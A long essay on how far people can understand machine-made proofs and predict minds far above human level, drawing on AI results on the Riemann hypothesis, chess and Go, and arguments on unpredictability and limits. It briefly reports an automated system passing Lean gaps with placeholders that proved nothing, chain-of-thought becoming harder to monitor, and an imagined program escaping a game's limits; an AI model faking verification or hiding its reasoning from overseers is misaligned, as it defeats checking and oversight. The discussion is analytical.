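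How much players understand is hard to judge from a record of their moves. A professional can copy a program's opening without knowing why it works, and the first to copy it will seem to have had a new idea. But the opponent will eventually play something the professional has not prepared for, and the professional must then respond without help, because players may not consult a program during a game. The improvement in play therefore probably comes from both memory and real understanding. It has not brought people to the strongest grade, since the best players still lose to the programs and still learn new moves from them.

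Commentators at first took AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee, for a mistake. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that mathematics had its own Move 37 in November 2026. By then mathematicians had several months' practice at making sense of proofs by machines.

### Machine proofs that people could follow

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. Erdős conjectured an upper limit on the number of pairs when there are many points, and most experts believed him for eighty years. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that exceed that limit.

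*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day as the result, which verified the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. They said that experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's version before the field could absorb it. One of the nine, Will Sawin, also published a paper that month with an explicit bound for the problem. These mathematicians understood the proof, because they could restate it and take it further.

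Park reports that an automated system could not fully write the proof in Lean because Lean's libraries lacked some of the number theory required. The system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. A second team finished a formal version only by assuming the two deepest results the proof depended on. So people understood this proof before any machine had checked all of it.

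A counterexample can be much easier to check than to understand. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported in the summer of 2026 that one of the company's models had found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. It holds that if a rule's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the rule, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another rule of the same kind can undo the first.

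Nothing can undo a rule that gives the same result for two different lists. To confirm a counterexample, a person can therefore calculate the determinant, apply the rule to two suitable lists and see that the results match. This proves the conjecture false, but it doesn't explain why such a rule exists or how anyone would come up with it. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, reportedly used AI to help understand the example.

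### The bound on the zeros of the zeta function

The best-documented case concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. These numbers correspond to points on a plane, and the function equals zero at infinitely many points within a certain vertical strip. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros lie on the line down the middle of the strip. Mathematicians care about the conjecture because the zeros' positions determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out.

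By 2026 people had proved that about 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's post *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) announced that an unreleased version of its AI model Claude had raised this to 67.2 percent. According to the post, two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a concise version for experts, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice.

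The proof builds on an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. Some zeros might be repeated, just as (x − 1)² = 0 has the solution 1 twice. A zero that occurs once is called simple. Montgomery's argument amounts to listing every zero as many times as it occurs and giving each entry a score of 2 minus the number of times that zero occurs. A simple zero scores 1, each copy of a double zero scores 0, and each copy of a triple zero scores −1. The total score therefore cannot be more than the number of simple zeros.

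Montgomery showed that the average number of occurrences, over all the entries in the list, is at most 4/3. The average score is then at least 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, so at least two thirds of the zeros are simple. To get this bound, he added up a quantity over all pairs of zeros and calculated the total from the prime numbers. If every zero is on the line, no pair contributes a negative amount, so the contribution from pairs that match a zero with itself cannot exceed the total. If some zeros are off the line, some pairs may contribute negative amounts and the argument fails, so Montgomery had to assume the Riemann hypothesis.

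*More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) presents Claude's way around this problem. Claude's method arranges the contributions of the zeros in a large matrix, a square table of numbers. Zeros on the line and pairs of zeros off it affect the matrix differently, and an inequality about matrices limits how much the pairs off the line can distort the count. This gives Montgomery's two thirds without his assumption, and the zeros it counts are both simple and on the line. A better choice of one function in the argument raises the figure to 67.25 percent.

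On 9 September, a month after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri published a proof that does not use the matrix. In *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, Lamzouri (2026) calls Claude's argument intricate and says that its main mechanism is "not immediately transparent". He instead proved a single inequality, which shows that Montgomery's count still works for the whole sum even if some pairs contribute negative amounts. Mathematicians had looked for a formula under which every pair contributes a positive amount. Lamzouri also explained that this natural approach could not have succeeded, because no useful formula has that property when zeros can lie anywhere on the plane.

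Lamzouri's version also gave two new results, one of which is that at least 88.76 percent of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. He had therefore summarised the argument, changed it and used it to prove something else, which is all that grasping it requires. Others quickly posted slightly higher figures. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) cites a claim of 67.3 percent from 11 August, the day after Anthropic's post. These higher figures are weaker evidence of human understanding, because a person can ask an AI model to improve a bound without following the proof.

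People could probably have found this argument themselves. Alpöge and Furman note that Goldston and a colleague, Ade Irma Suriajaya, had already identified the obstacle in print and asked what would follow if someone removed it. The matrix inequality is an elementary consequence of a known one. Claude's advantage seems to have been how much it could try. Over two sessions it produced more than 600 approaches, read 54 papers and ran about sixty copies of itself on parts of the problem, only two of which made the key steps.

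The employee who set the task, Jarred Sumner, is not a mathematician by training. He knew what the model was trying to do, but he would have needed others to tell him whether it had succeeded.

### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge did not publish a paper explaining it.

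The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. (Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which the proof depends.) The statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), expresses full confidence that the proof is correct and gives four reasons:

1. The hypothesis as stated in Mathlib is the right one, and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed its wording.
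2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had reported doing this, and they all got the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

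Mathematicians had better grounds for believing this proof than for believing most proofs in journals, where a few referees may have read each line once. But hardly anyone could say why the hypothesis was true. Mathematicians had gone straight to the third grade of understanding, checking by machine, without reaching the fourth, whereas with the unit distance problem, people had grasped the proof first.

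Machine checking was already valuable because mathematicians have proved many theorems on the condition that the Riemann hypothesis holds, and a correct proof establishes all of them, whether or not anyone understands it. Other benefits depend on understanding the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, who said that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

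Even Alpöge understood only part of his proof. He had steered the work towards an approach he knew from a simpler problem, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his description of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

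Alpöge also said in his announcement that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, and news reports repeated the figure. Three days later he said it was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him explaining that he found large numbers funny and thought he could not produce anything readable anyway. He also conceded that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages. That number is also uncertain, because Alpöge had not released a written version to check it against.

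### Whether the proof was deep or badly explained

Landymore's headline may support the thought experiment's stronger conclusion, that people cannot understand minds far above their own. That depends on why mathematicians could not read the proof.

Some proofs are unreadable only because of the way they are written. For example, a printout of every attempt to cover the cut chessboard with dominoes would be unreadable, but the colouring argument proves the same result in a few lines.

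Other proofs stay hard however well someone writes them, because a reader may need years of study to learn the concepts or may have to hold too many of them in mind at once. The practical way to tell whether the writing or the ideas make a proof hard is to rewrite it well and see if it is still hard to understand.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter versions of Alpöge's proof on 25 November. One has about 76,000 lines, and the other, written to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Because both prove the same results as the original, it took only five days to find that over 99 percent of the original code was unnecessary.

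The more readable version is about four times as long as the compact one, so a proof's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. A programmer can shorten a proof by squeezing several steps into one line, which makes it harder to follow.

The ideas that remained are easier to summarise than 17 million lines would suggest. They start from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions.

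Stepanov's repeats come from calculus, and they are hard to reproduce with whole numbers, which have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which roughly replaces one repeat. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, or about a thousand links for a sum up to a million.

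Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. Number theorists have long used this approach. For example, if a whole number is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000, it must be 0. A student can quickly see why this is true, but not how to build the objects the proof needs.

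On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb, it deals with a weighted sum over certain prime numbers, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Holtz proves that if this sum stays below a certain bound, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the critical line would make the sum exceed that bound. She does not prove that the sum stays below the bound, which is the hardest part of the argument, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for that part.

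Someone who reads Holtz's note can therefore understand one part of the proof and trust a machine for the rest, as mathematicians have done with the four-colour theorem since 1976. Judging by Rubinstein's steps, though, the rest of this proof seems to have a structure people can learn, unlike the long list of unrelated cases in the four-colour proof.

Learning it will take a while. The second version of Rubinstein's account, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and leaves several intermediate results without a proof that people can easily follow. Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI models did much of the writing, and no independent human had reviewed either account in full. So much of the difficulty remained after the rewriting, at least for the first two weeks.

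Part of this difficulty is breadth. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of the links between its steps join different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic and based partly on file names. But the result fits Alpöge's remark that the proof contains an astounding amount of mathematics. Few people know 12 fields well, though a group of specialists could cover them, much as about a hundred people covered the classification of finite simple groups.

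Zador also writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Elliptic curves and theta functions are human inventions, and doctoral students learn about them every year. The argument about cognitive closure concerns concepts that people cannot form, and nobody has pointed to one in the proof.

The best explanation of the headline is that the proof was unreadable mainly because nobody had tried to make it readable, and that experts are learning the hard argument underneath at a fairly normal speed. The second half could be wrong. If specialists still can't explain the central inequality after several years of work, the case for real depth will be much stronger. Two weeks of confusion is very little evidence, since mathematicians took about twenty years to find and repair a gap in the classification.

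Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, is some evidence about whether people could have found a proof themselves. According to thezvi, the draft is far from ready, and Masullo himself says it has a number of problems. If it can be repaired, at least one person was capable of even the strongest grade of understanding here, but its failure wouldn't show that people couldn't have found a proof.

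Many of the people explaining the proof have used AI to do it. Rubinstein had help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Holtz from ChatGPT. This is sensible, but it again raises the risk that a fluent explanation will be convincing but wrong. Somebody has to compare the English explanation with the code, because a computer can't confirm that the two match in the way it can confirm that Sernau's shorter code proves the same theorem as the original.

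A shortage of experts could become a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of any one proof. According to TechSpot, OpenAI released hundreds of major proofs at once in October 2026. If each needs a month of work from an expert like Lamzouri, most of them will wait a long time. People would then fail to understand a great deal of machine mathematics that they were capable of understanding. The imagined population could produce ideas much faster than this, and we might not understand many of them simply because nobody had had time to study them.

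### Reading the reasoning inside a machine

A finished proof shows why a conclusion is true, but not necessarily how the machine reached it. Researchers have tried to learn how by looking inside the network.

Park describes one of the clearest examples, in which researchers trained a small network to add numbers on a kind of clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 40 plus 90 is 17, because the hand passes the top and starts again. When the researchers examined the network's internal workings, they found that it turned each number into an angle, combined the angles with trigonometric formulas, and read off the answer from the total rotation. Nobody had taught it this method, and it could have memorised the answers instead.

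The researchers fully understood the method, and anyone who has studied trigonometry can follow it. Park argues that they could recognise it only because they already knew the mathematics. If the network had used mathematics that nobody had discovered, they would have seen the same numbers but might have been unable to make sense of them.

Schut's experiment suggests a way around this. Her team found patterns in AlphaZero that chess players had no name for, and used examples to teach players those patterns. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported on internal representations that words can express, which are the easiest kind for people to learn about. When an idea has no words yet, well-chosen examples may be the best way to start teaching it, as they often are with children.

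Many AI models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The discovery of the August bound left a long record of this kind. Alpöge and Furman's paper refers to a 95-page account of the two most important runs and a complete annotated transcript of one of them. The record shows how one copy of Claude worked for three and a half hours. It set out to bound a different quantity, found that its approach gave no useful information, and then reversed the calculation and got a bound on the zeros. A mathematician would have no trouble following this quite ordinary route to a discovery.

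Such records may not always be so helpful. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

Even a clear record might leave out what mattered, since a model can write down one line of thought while other calculations in the network determine its answer. This does little harm with a proof, which is correct or incorrect however the model reached it. It is much more serious if people want to know what the model is aiming at. Knowing its aims is only the weakest grade of understanding, but even a perfect proof doesn't provide it.

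### How far the evidence reaches

Claude learned mathematics from human writing. Its proofs use human definitions, cite human theorems and fit into a library that people built, so it is not very surprising that people can learn to read them. The imagined population might have had centuries to develop its own mathematics, and an argument that took one of its members a minute might rely on many books we had never seen. Our success in reading Claude's proofs is only weak evidence that we could follow that argument.

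AlphaZero is a partial exception, because it learned without human games. But chess has only 64 squares and a short list of rules, and people have studied it for centuries. That makes AlphaZero's ideas about chess easier to teach than ideas about a subject people have not thought of yet.

These machines are also much less uniformly capable than a mind that is better than us at nearly everything. By early 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest superhuman Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, largely because KataGo failed to detect when a large ring of its own stones was about to die. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, understood this weakness well enough to beat a top program in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

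Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the same doubt about mathematics. A model's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the model might still be bad at planning a wedding. Mathematics is also the subject where people can most reliably check a stranger's work. If a machine had produced an equally important argument about how to run a country, no equivalent of Lean could have confirmed it the next day.

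These are all reasons to think the population would be harder to understand than Claude or AlphaZero. One reason it might be easier is that a population better than us at nearly everything would presumably be better at teaching too. If its members wanted us to understand a proof, they could watch where we got stuck, choose better examples, and start again from something we already knew. AlphaZero cannot explain anything, and the Lean code of November was never meant as an explanation, so the people who made sense of the code had to do most of the explaining themselves, with help from AI models.

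## What can be predicted about minds far above human level

The grandmasters and mathematicians studied moves and proofs that a machine had already produced, but a forecaster has to say something about a smarter mind before it has done anything. The novelist Vernor Vinge faced this problem when he tried to write a story similar to the one he most wanted to tell, about the first human with amplified intelligence. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

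Campbell had a point, since authors can't invent thoughts cleverer than any they can have themselves. But an author can still say who wins the chess match, and a forecaster can sometimes predict the winner without knowing the moves.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted, so a weaker player can't always predict them. This limit is called Vingean unpredictability. It applied even to Deep Blue's programmers, because the program played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win.

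*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the same argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. The proof rules out predicting every decision, but some may still be predictable, just as a beginner can often see that a chess master is about to take an undefended queen. It also assumes that people have to work out the decisions themselves, but someone with an identical copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves by running the copy.

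Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show what we know about a stronger player. Suppose that at each turn you write down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random, using your percentages as the odds. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

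The difference is clearest when a move surprises you. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably a blunder. Your belief that Deep Blue is good at chess is therefore a belief about how the game will end, separate from your forecasts of its moves.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves and would guess the same next move for either, but he would still bet on Kasparov to win. If their Elo ratings were 800 points apart, the bet would be nearly safe.

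His other example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will reach the airport, because his friend wants him to catch his flight and knows the city well enough to get there. He can predict this without knowing where the journey started or whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction.

### Knowing what the mind wants

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay did not find this strange. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating responds to these changes, so he can predict the temperature without predicting them.

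Another reader objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. The reply was that anyone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where the ball would finish, without supposing that it had a goal. The RandomBlue example shows that to predict the outcome of a chess game, you need to know not only the odds of each move but also that the player is trying to win.

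As with a thermostat, we can predict where a great mind will end up without understanding how it thinks. We need to know its goal and have good reason to think it can keep correcting its course until it gets there.

From an IQ of 400, we could infer something about the population's ability but nothing about its goals. If a chess grandmaster has decided to let her six-year-old son win, a prediction based on their ratings will be wrong, and her skill makes her loss more certain. Likewise, "the population would succeed" isn't a forecast without specifying what the population would be trying to do.

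We might learn a mind's goal by watching it. If its past actions have led to similar results, we can guess that it wanted those results and expect more of them. This is how we learn what most strangers want, but it fails when two goals have so far led to the same behaviour. For example, a driver going to the airport hotel and one going to the terminal take the same road until the last roundabout.

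Some predictions need less knowledge of the goal. An example on Arbital is a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, even if we had no idea what the power was for, because power is useful for many purposes. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to require the same means.

Yampolskiy quotes much bolder predictions from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that economics could partly predict how competing agents would behave, and that one could forecast much of the future from the values of the people who built the first superintelligence.

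The prediction about values has the right form because it starts from a goal. The prediction about colonisation is weaker. More space and energy would help with many goals, but a population that wanted to write music and be left alone might stay at home, and the thought experiment doesn't rule that out.

### Strategies we would not recognise

A mind is cognitively uncontainable if we can't think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a stronger version, in which the mind knows facts that we don't, so we wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if we saw it in advance. If you asked someone in the 11th century how to cool a house, they might suggest running river water over the walls. If you showed them a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its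 temperature or what electricity can do.

The LessWrong page *strong uncontainability* makes this idea testable. A mind is strongly uncontainable if we can know its exact plan and still not expect the plan to work until someone tells us more about the world. Researchers could ask a machine for a set of detailed plans, mix them with plans they had good reason to think were useless, and have experts rate them all before anyone tried them. If the experts rated the machine's plans as badly as the useless ones, and the machine's plans then worked, that would be good evidence of strong uncontainability. A single success would not be enough, because experts are sometimes wrong and bad plans sometimes work by luck.

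Surprise alone is weak evidence that a machine is more capable than us. Arbital points out that a less capable machine could surprise us by searching among options that people rarely consider. The commentators who first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake knew all the rules of Go. They failed to recognise a good strategy because they lacked a better judgment of the position, not because they were missing a fact about the world.

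The history of science gives us good reason to expect strategies of the stronger kind. People in the 20th century had solutions that nobody in the 10th century could have recognised, although they had the same sort of brain. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation to know all the facts that matter. The page also argues that surprises are most likely in subjects that are complicated and partly unknown, such as human psychology.

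We might still understand the strategy once someone explained it, as with penicillin. The same page treats it as an open question whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. Only powers like that would support the stronger conclusion.

Uncontainability also depends on the task. It doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves. Arbital gives a far-fetched exception, in which a program might use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent in the face. The example shows that a game has fixed limits only as long as nobody can act outside it.

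### Limits on any mind

We can also predict at least three kinds of limit on what the population could do. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe, and so was uncertain of nothing. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that people who write about superintelligence often tacitly assume something similar.

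First, the population would still be bound by physical law. It couldn't turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave the nuclei alone. It very probably couldn't travel faster than light either. *Strong uncontainability* offers a little extra evidence for this from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such an old and large universe. If faster-than-light travel were possible, their absence would be even harder to explain.

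These limits need careful wording. A chemist in 1850 would have been right to say that no mixture of chemicals would ever turn lead into gold, but wrong to say that nobody would ever do it. Physicists at CERN have since done it, in tiny amounts, by sending lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light.

Some problems have no general method of solution. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If somebody wrote such a tester, somebody else could write a program that runs the tester on its own code, then runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The tester would be wrong about this program, so a tester that is always right can't exist.

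Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, extends this result to nearly every question about what programs do. The population would face the same limit if its thinking is a kind of computation. Its members could still settle many individual cases that we can't, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every case.

The third limit is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless. Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, a detailed weather simulation is less accurate than the historical average for that place.

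Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that someone invents instruments a thousand times more accurate. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the better forecast takes ten extra doublings, or about twenty days, to become as bad as the old one. In general,

extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in accuracy).

Instruments a million times better would add about forty days. To add a year, they would have to be about 10^55 times better. Intelligence could help design better instruments, but each further twenty days would require another thousandfold improvement.

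The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), studied a conventional physics-based weather model. Large errors in the model double about every two days, but very small ones grow much faster. Within 6 to 12 hours, they change which clouds form, and the differences then spread to larger weather systems. When Selz and Craig made the starting errors up to a thousand times smaller, the length of a useful forecast levelled off at about 12 or 13 days. The twenty extra days in the example are therefore probably far too many.

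Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit and conclude that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for much longer. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

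But they needed to know the later weather to find those starting conditions, and they offer no way to find them in time for a real forecast. The same starting conditions also helped a second AI model much less, so some of the adjustments seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Selz and Craig found that current AI models do not correctly reproduce how tiny errors grow, and they trust the conventional model more on this question. Whichever side is right, there is no reason to think the population could predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year.

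It is often possible to plan well for something without being able to predict it. An engineer can build a roof that will survive the next storm without knowing when the storm will come. In the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter said that people would ask a superintelligence for plans that work despite unpredictable events, not for predictions of those events.

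This reply also weakens one of Heninger and Johnson's suggestions. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and think that some human behaviour is probably unpredictable as a result, which would make people harder to manipulate. It isn't known whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. But even if it is, a good salesman can persuade people without planning the whole conversation in advance, because he listens to each answer and adjusts, as the thermostat does.

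### What more intelligence achieves

Even if we knew what the population wanted, we would still have to know how much its intelligence would help. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think it would help enormously. They argue that groups of people have often used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did, though their brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

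Small advantages can compound. If two societies start with equally good tools, and one improves them by 3 percent a year and the other by 2 percent, the first society's tools will be about 2.7 times as good as the second's after a century. The conquistadors are a less clear example, because smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population and tens of thousands of local allies fought on the Spanish side. Their case shows that a small group can win a great deal when circumstances favour it, but it is hard to say how much of the victory came from better thinking.

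Others expect diminishing returns to intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet suggested in March 2026 that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, because further improvements soon hardly matter. He thinks the smartest humans are close to the limit but not at it. He also expects machines to be faster and have better memories, although people can get some of these benefits from tools. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower prediction that is easier to test. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance.

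Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about elections, where chance limits forecasts as it does for next year's rain. But their argument applies only to tasks where chance severely limits performance. Chollet's view is harder to assess, because nobody knows how close human intelligence already is to the limit he describes. Even if he is right, a large population could achieve a great deal by putting more minds to work on more problems.

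A different argument for modest returns is that thinking is only one part of most projects. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (October 2026), a Korea Times column by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the Manhattan Project as its main example. Mukunda takes his figures from the historian Alex Wellerstein. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Even if the physicists' work had been free and instant, the project would still have needed the plants.

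Wellerstein's figures show where the money went, but better ideas might have saved more than 4 percent of it, because the methods used in the plants were ideas too. One of the main ways of enriching uranium in the 1940s was to pump it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers, which took a huge amount of electricity. The centrifuges that later replaced this method use roughly a fiftieth as much. A cleverer population might have started with centrifuges, and the percentages would then have been quite different.

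Some delays are harder to shorten by thinking. Mukunda points out that a cancer treatment has to be tested on living bodies, which take years to respond. If a drug needs two years of research and eight years of trials, instant research would still leave the eight years of trials. Mukunda grants that intelligence might improve the "hit rate", and this could matter more than he suggests. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. A population that could pick the successful ones in advance would get up to ten times as many treatments from the same number of trials, though each treatment would still take eight years.

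Mukunda also describes Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but whose aeroplane fell into the Potomac in 1903. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and their aeroplane flew. Mukunda rightly concludes that intelligence depends on feedback, but the wind tunnel was a clever way to get feedback quickly, and we should expect very intelligent people to think of more devices like it.

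His claim that research gets harder, as it did with graphene, is better supported. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that the research staff needed to double the density of computer chips has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s.

### Whether people with the highest IQs achieve the most

Sceptics also point to people already at the top of the scale. Most people on online lists of the highest IQs are little known for anything else. One man with a reported IQ of about 200 has worked in a series of manual jobs, and another has written for television quiz shows. If an IQ of 200 does so little for a person, sceptics question whether an IQ of 400 would do more.

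The lists are poor evidence. Since nobody alive is likely to score 200 on the modern scale, most of these scores must come from the old ratio method or from unreliable tests. The lists also leave out very able people who became known for something else. One example is Terence Tao, who is known for his work in mathematics. When he was eight, he scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

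A better test is to choose children by their scores and see what happens to them. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. He gave the SAT to children of about 12 or 13, since ordinary school tests were too easy to distinguish the best of them. His successors followed 320 people who had scored among the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44 percent of them had a doctorate or a professional degree in medicine or law, compared with about 2 percent of Americans.

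The study also compared people within the top 1 percent in mathematics. Those in the top quarter of that group later earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and obtained more patents than those in the bottom quarter. Extra ability therefore seems to keep helping well above the level needed for a university degree. Able children also get better teaching and more encouragement, which may explain some of the difference.

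An older study is less favourable to IQ tests. In 1921 Lewis Terman began to follow about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of 140 or more. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom his team had tested and rejected, both later won the prize in physics. However, Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 very clever children would usually include no winners.

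Both sides are partly right. Suppose that test scores correlate at 0.5 with some kind of achievement. People who score 5 standard deviations above average on the test will then be, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above average in achievement, or in about the top 1 in 160. About 50 million people alive today would do at least that well, nearly all of them with lower test scores. People with the highest IQs will rarely be the highest achievers, even if every additional point helps.

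Extending this result to an IQ of 400 would be a mistake, because the top 1 in 10,000 corresponds to an IQ of only about 156. On the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends IQ as a measure of how people differ within the narrow human range, but calls it completely irrelevant to AI. The sceptics' examples call for the same caution, because they are people who are extremely good at tests and may be ordinary in other ways, whereas the population is supposed to be far better than us at nearly everything.

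### Forecasts for the population

If the population tried to cure Alzheimer's disease, we could reasonably expect it to make much faster progress than we have, because nobody has shown that people are close to the best possible performance in medicine. Any cure would still have to obey the laws of chemistry, and the population would probably have to wait for some patients' bodies to respond.

We couldn't say how the population's cure for Alzheimer's would work, and we might dismiss the method on sight if it depended on facts we don't know. Predicting when they would find it would also be rash. The driver in Yudkowsky's example had to catch a flight at a set time, but we don't know how many trials a cure needs, or whether the population would have to invent new instruments first.

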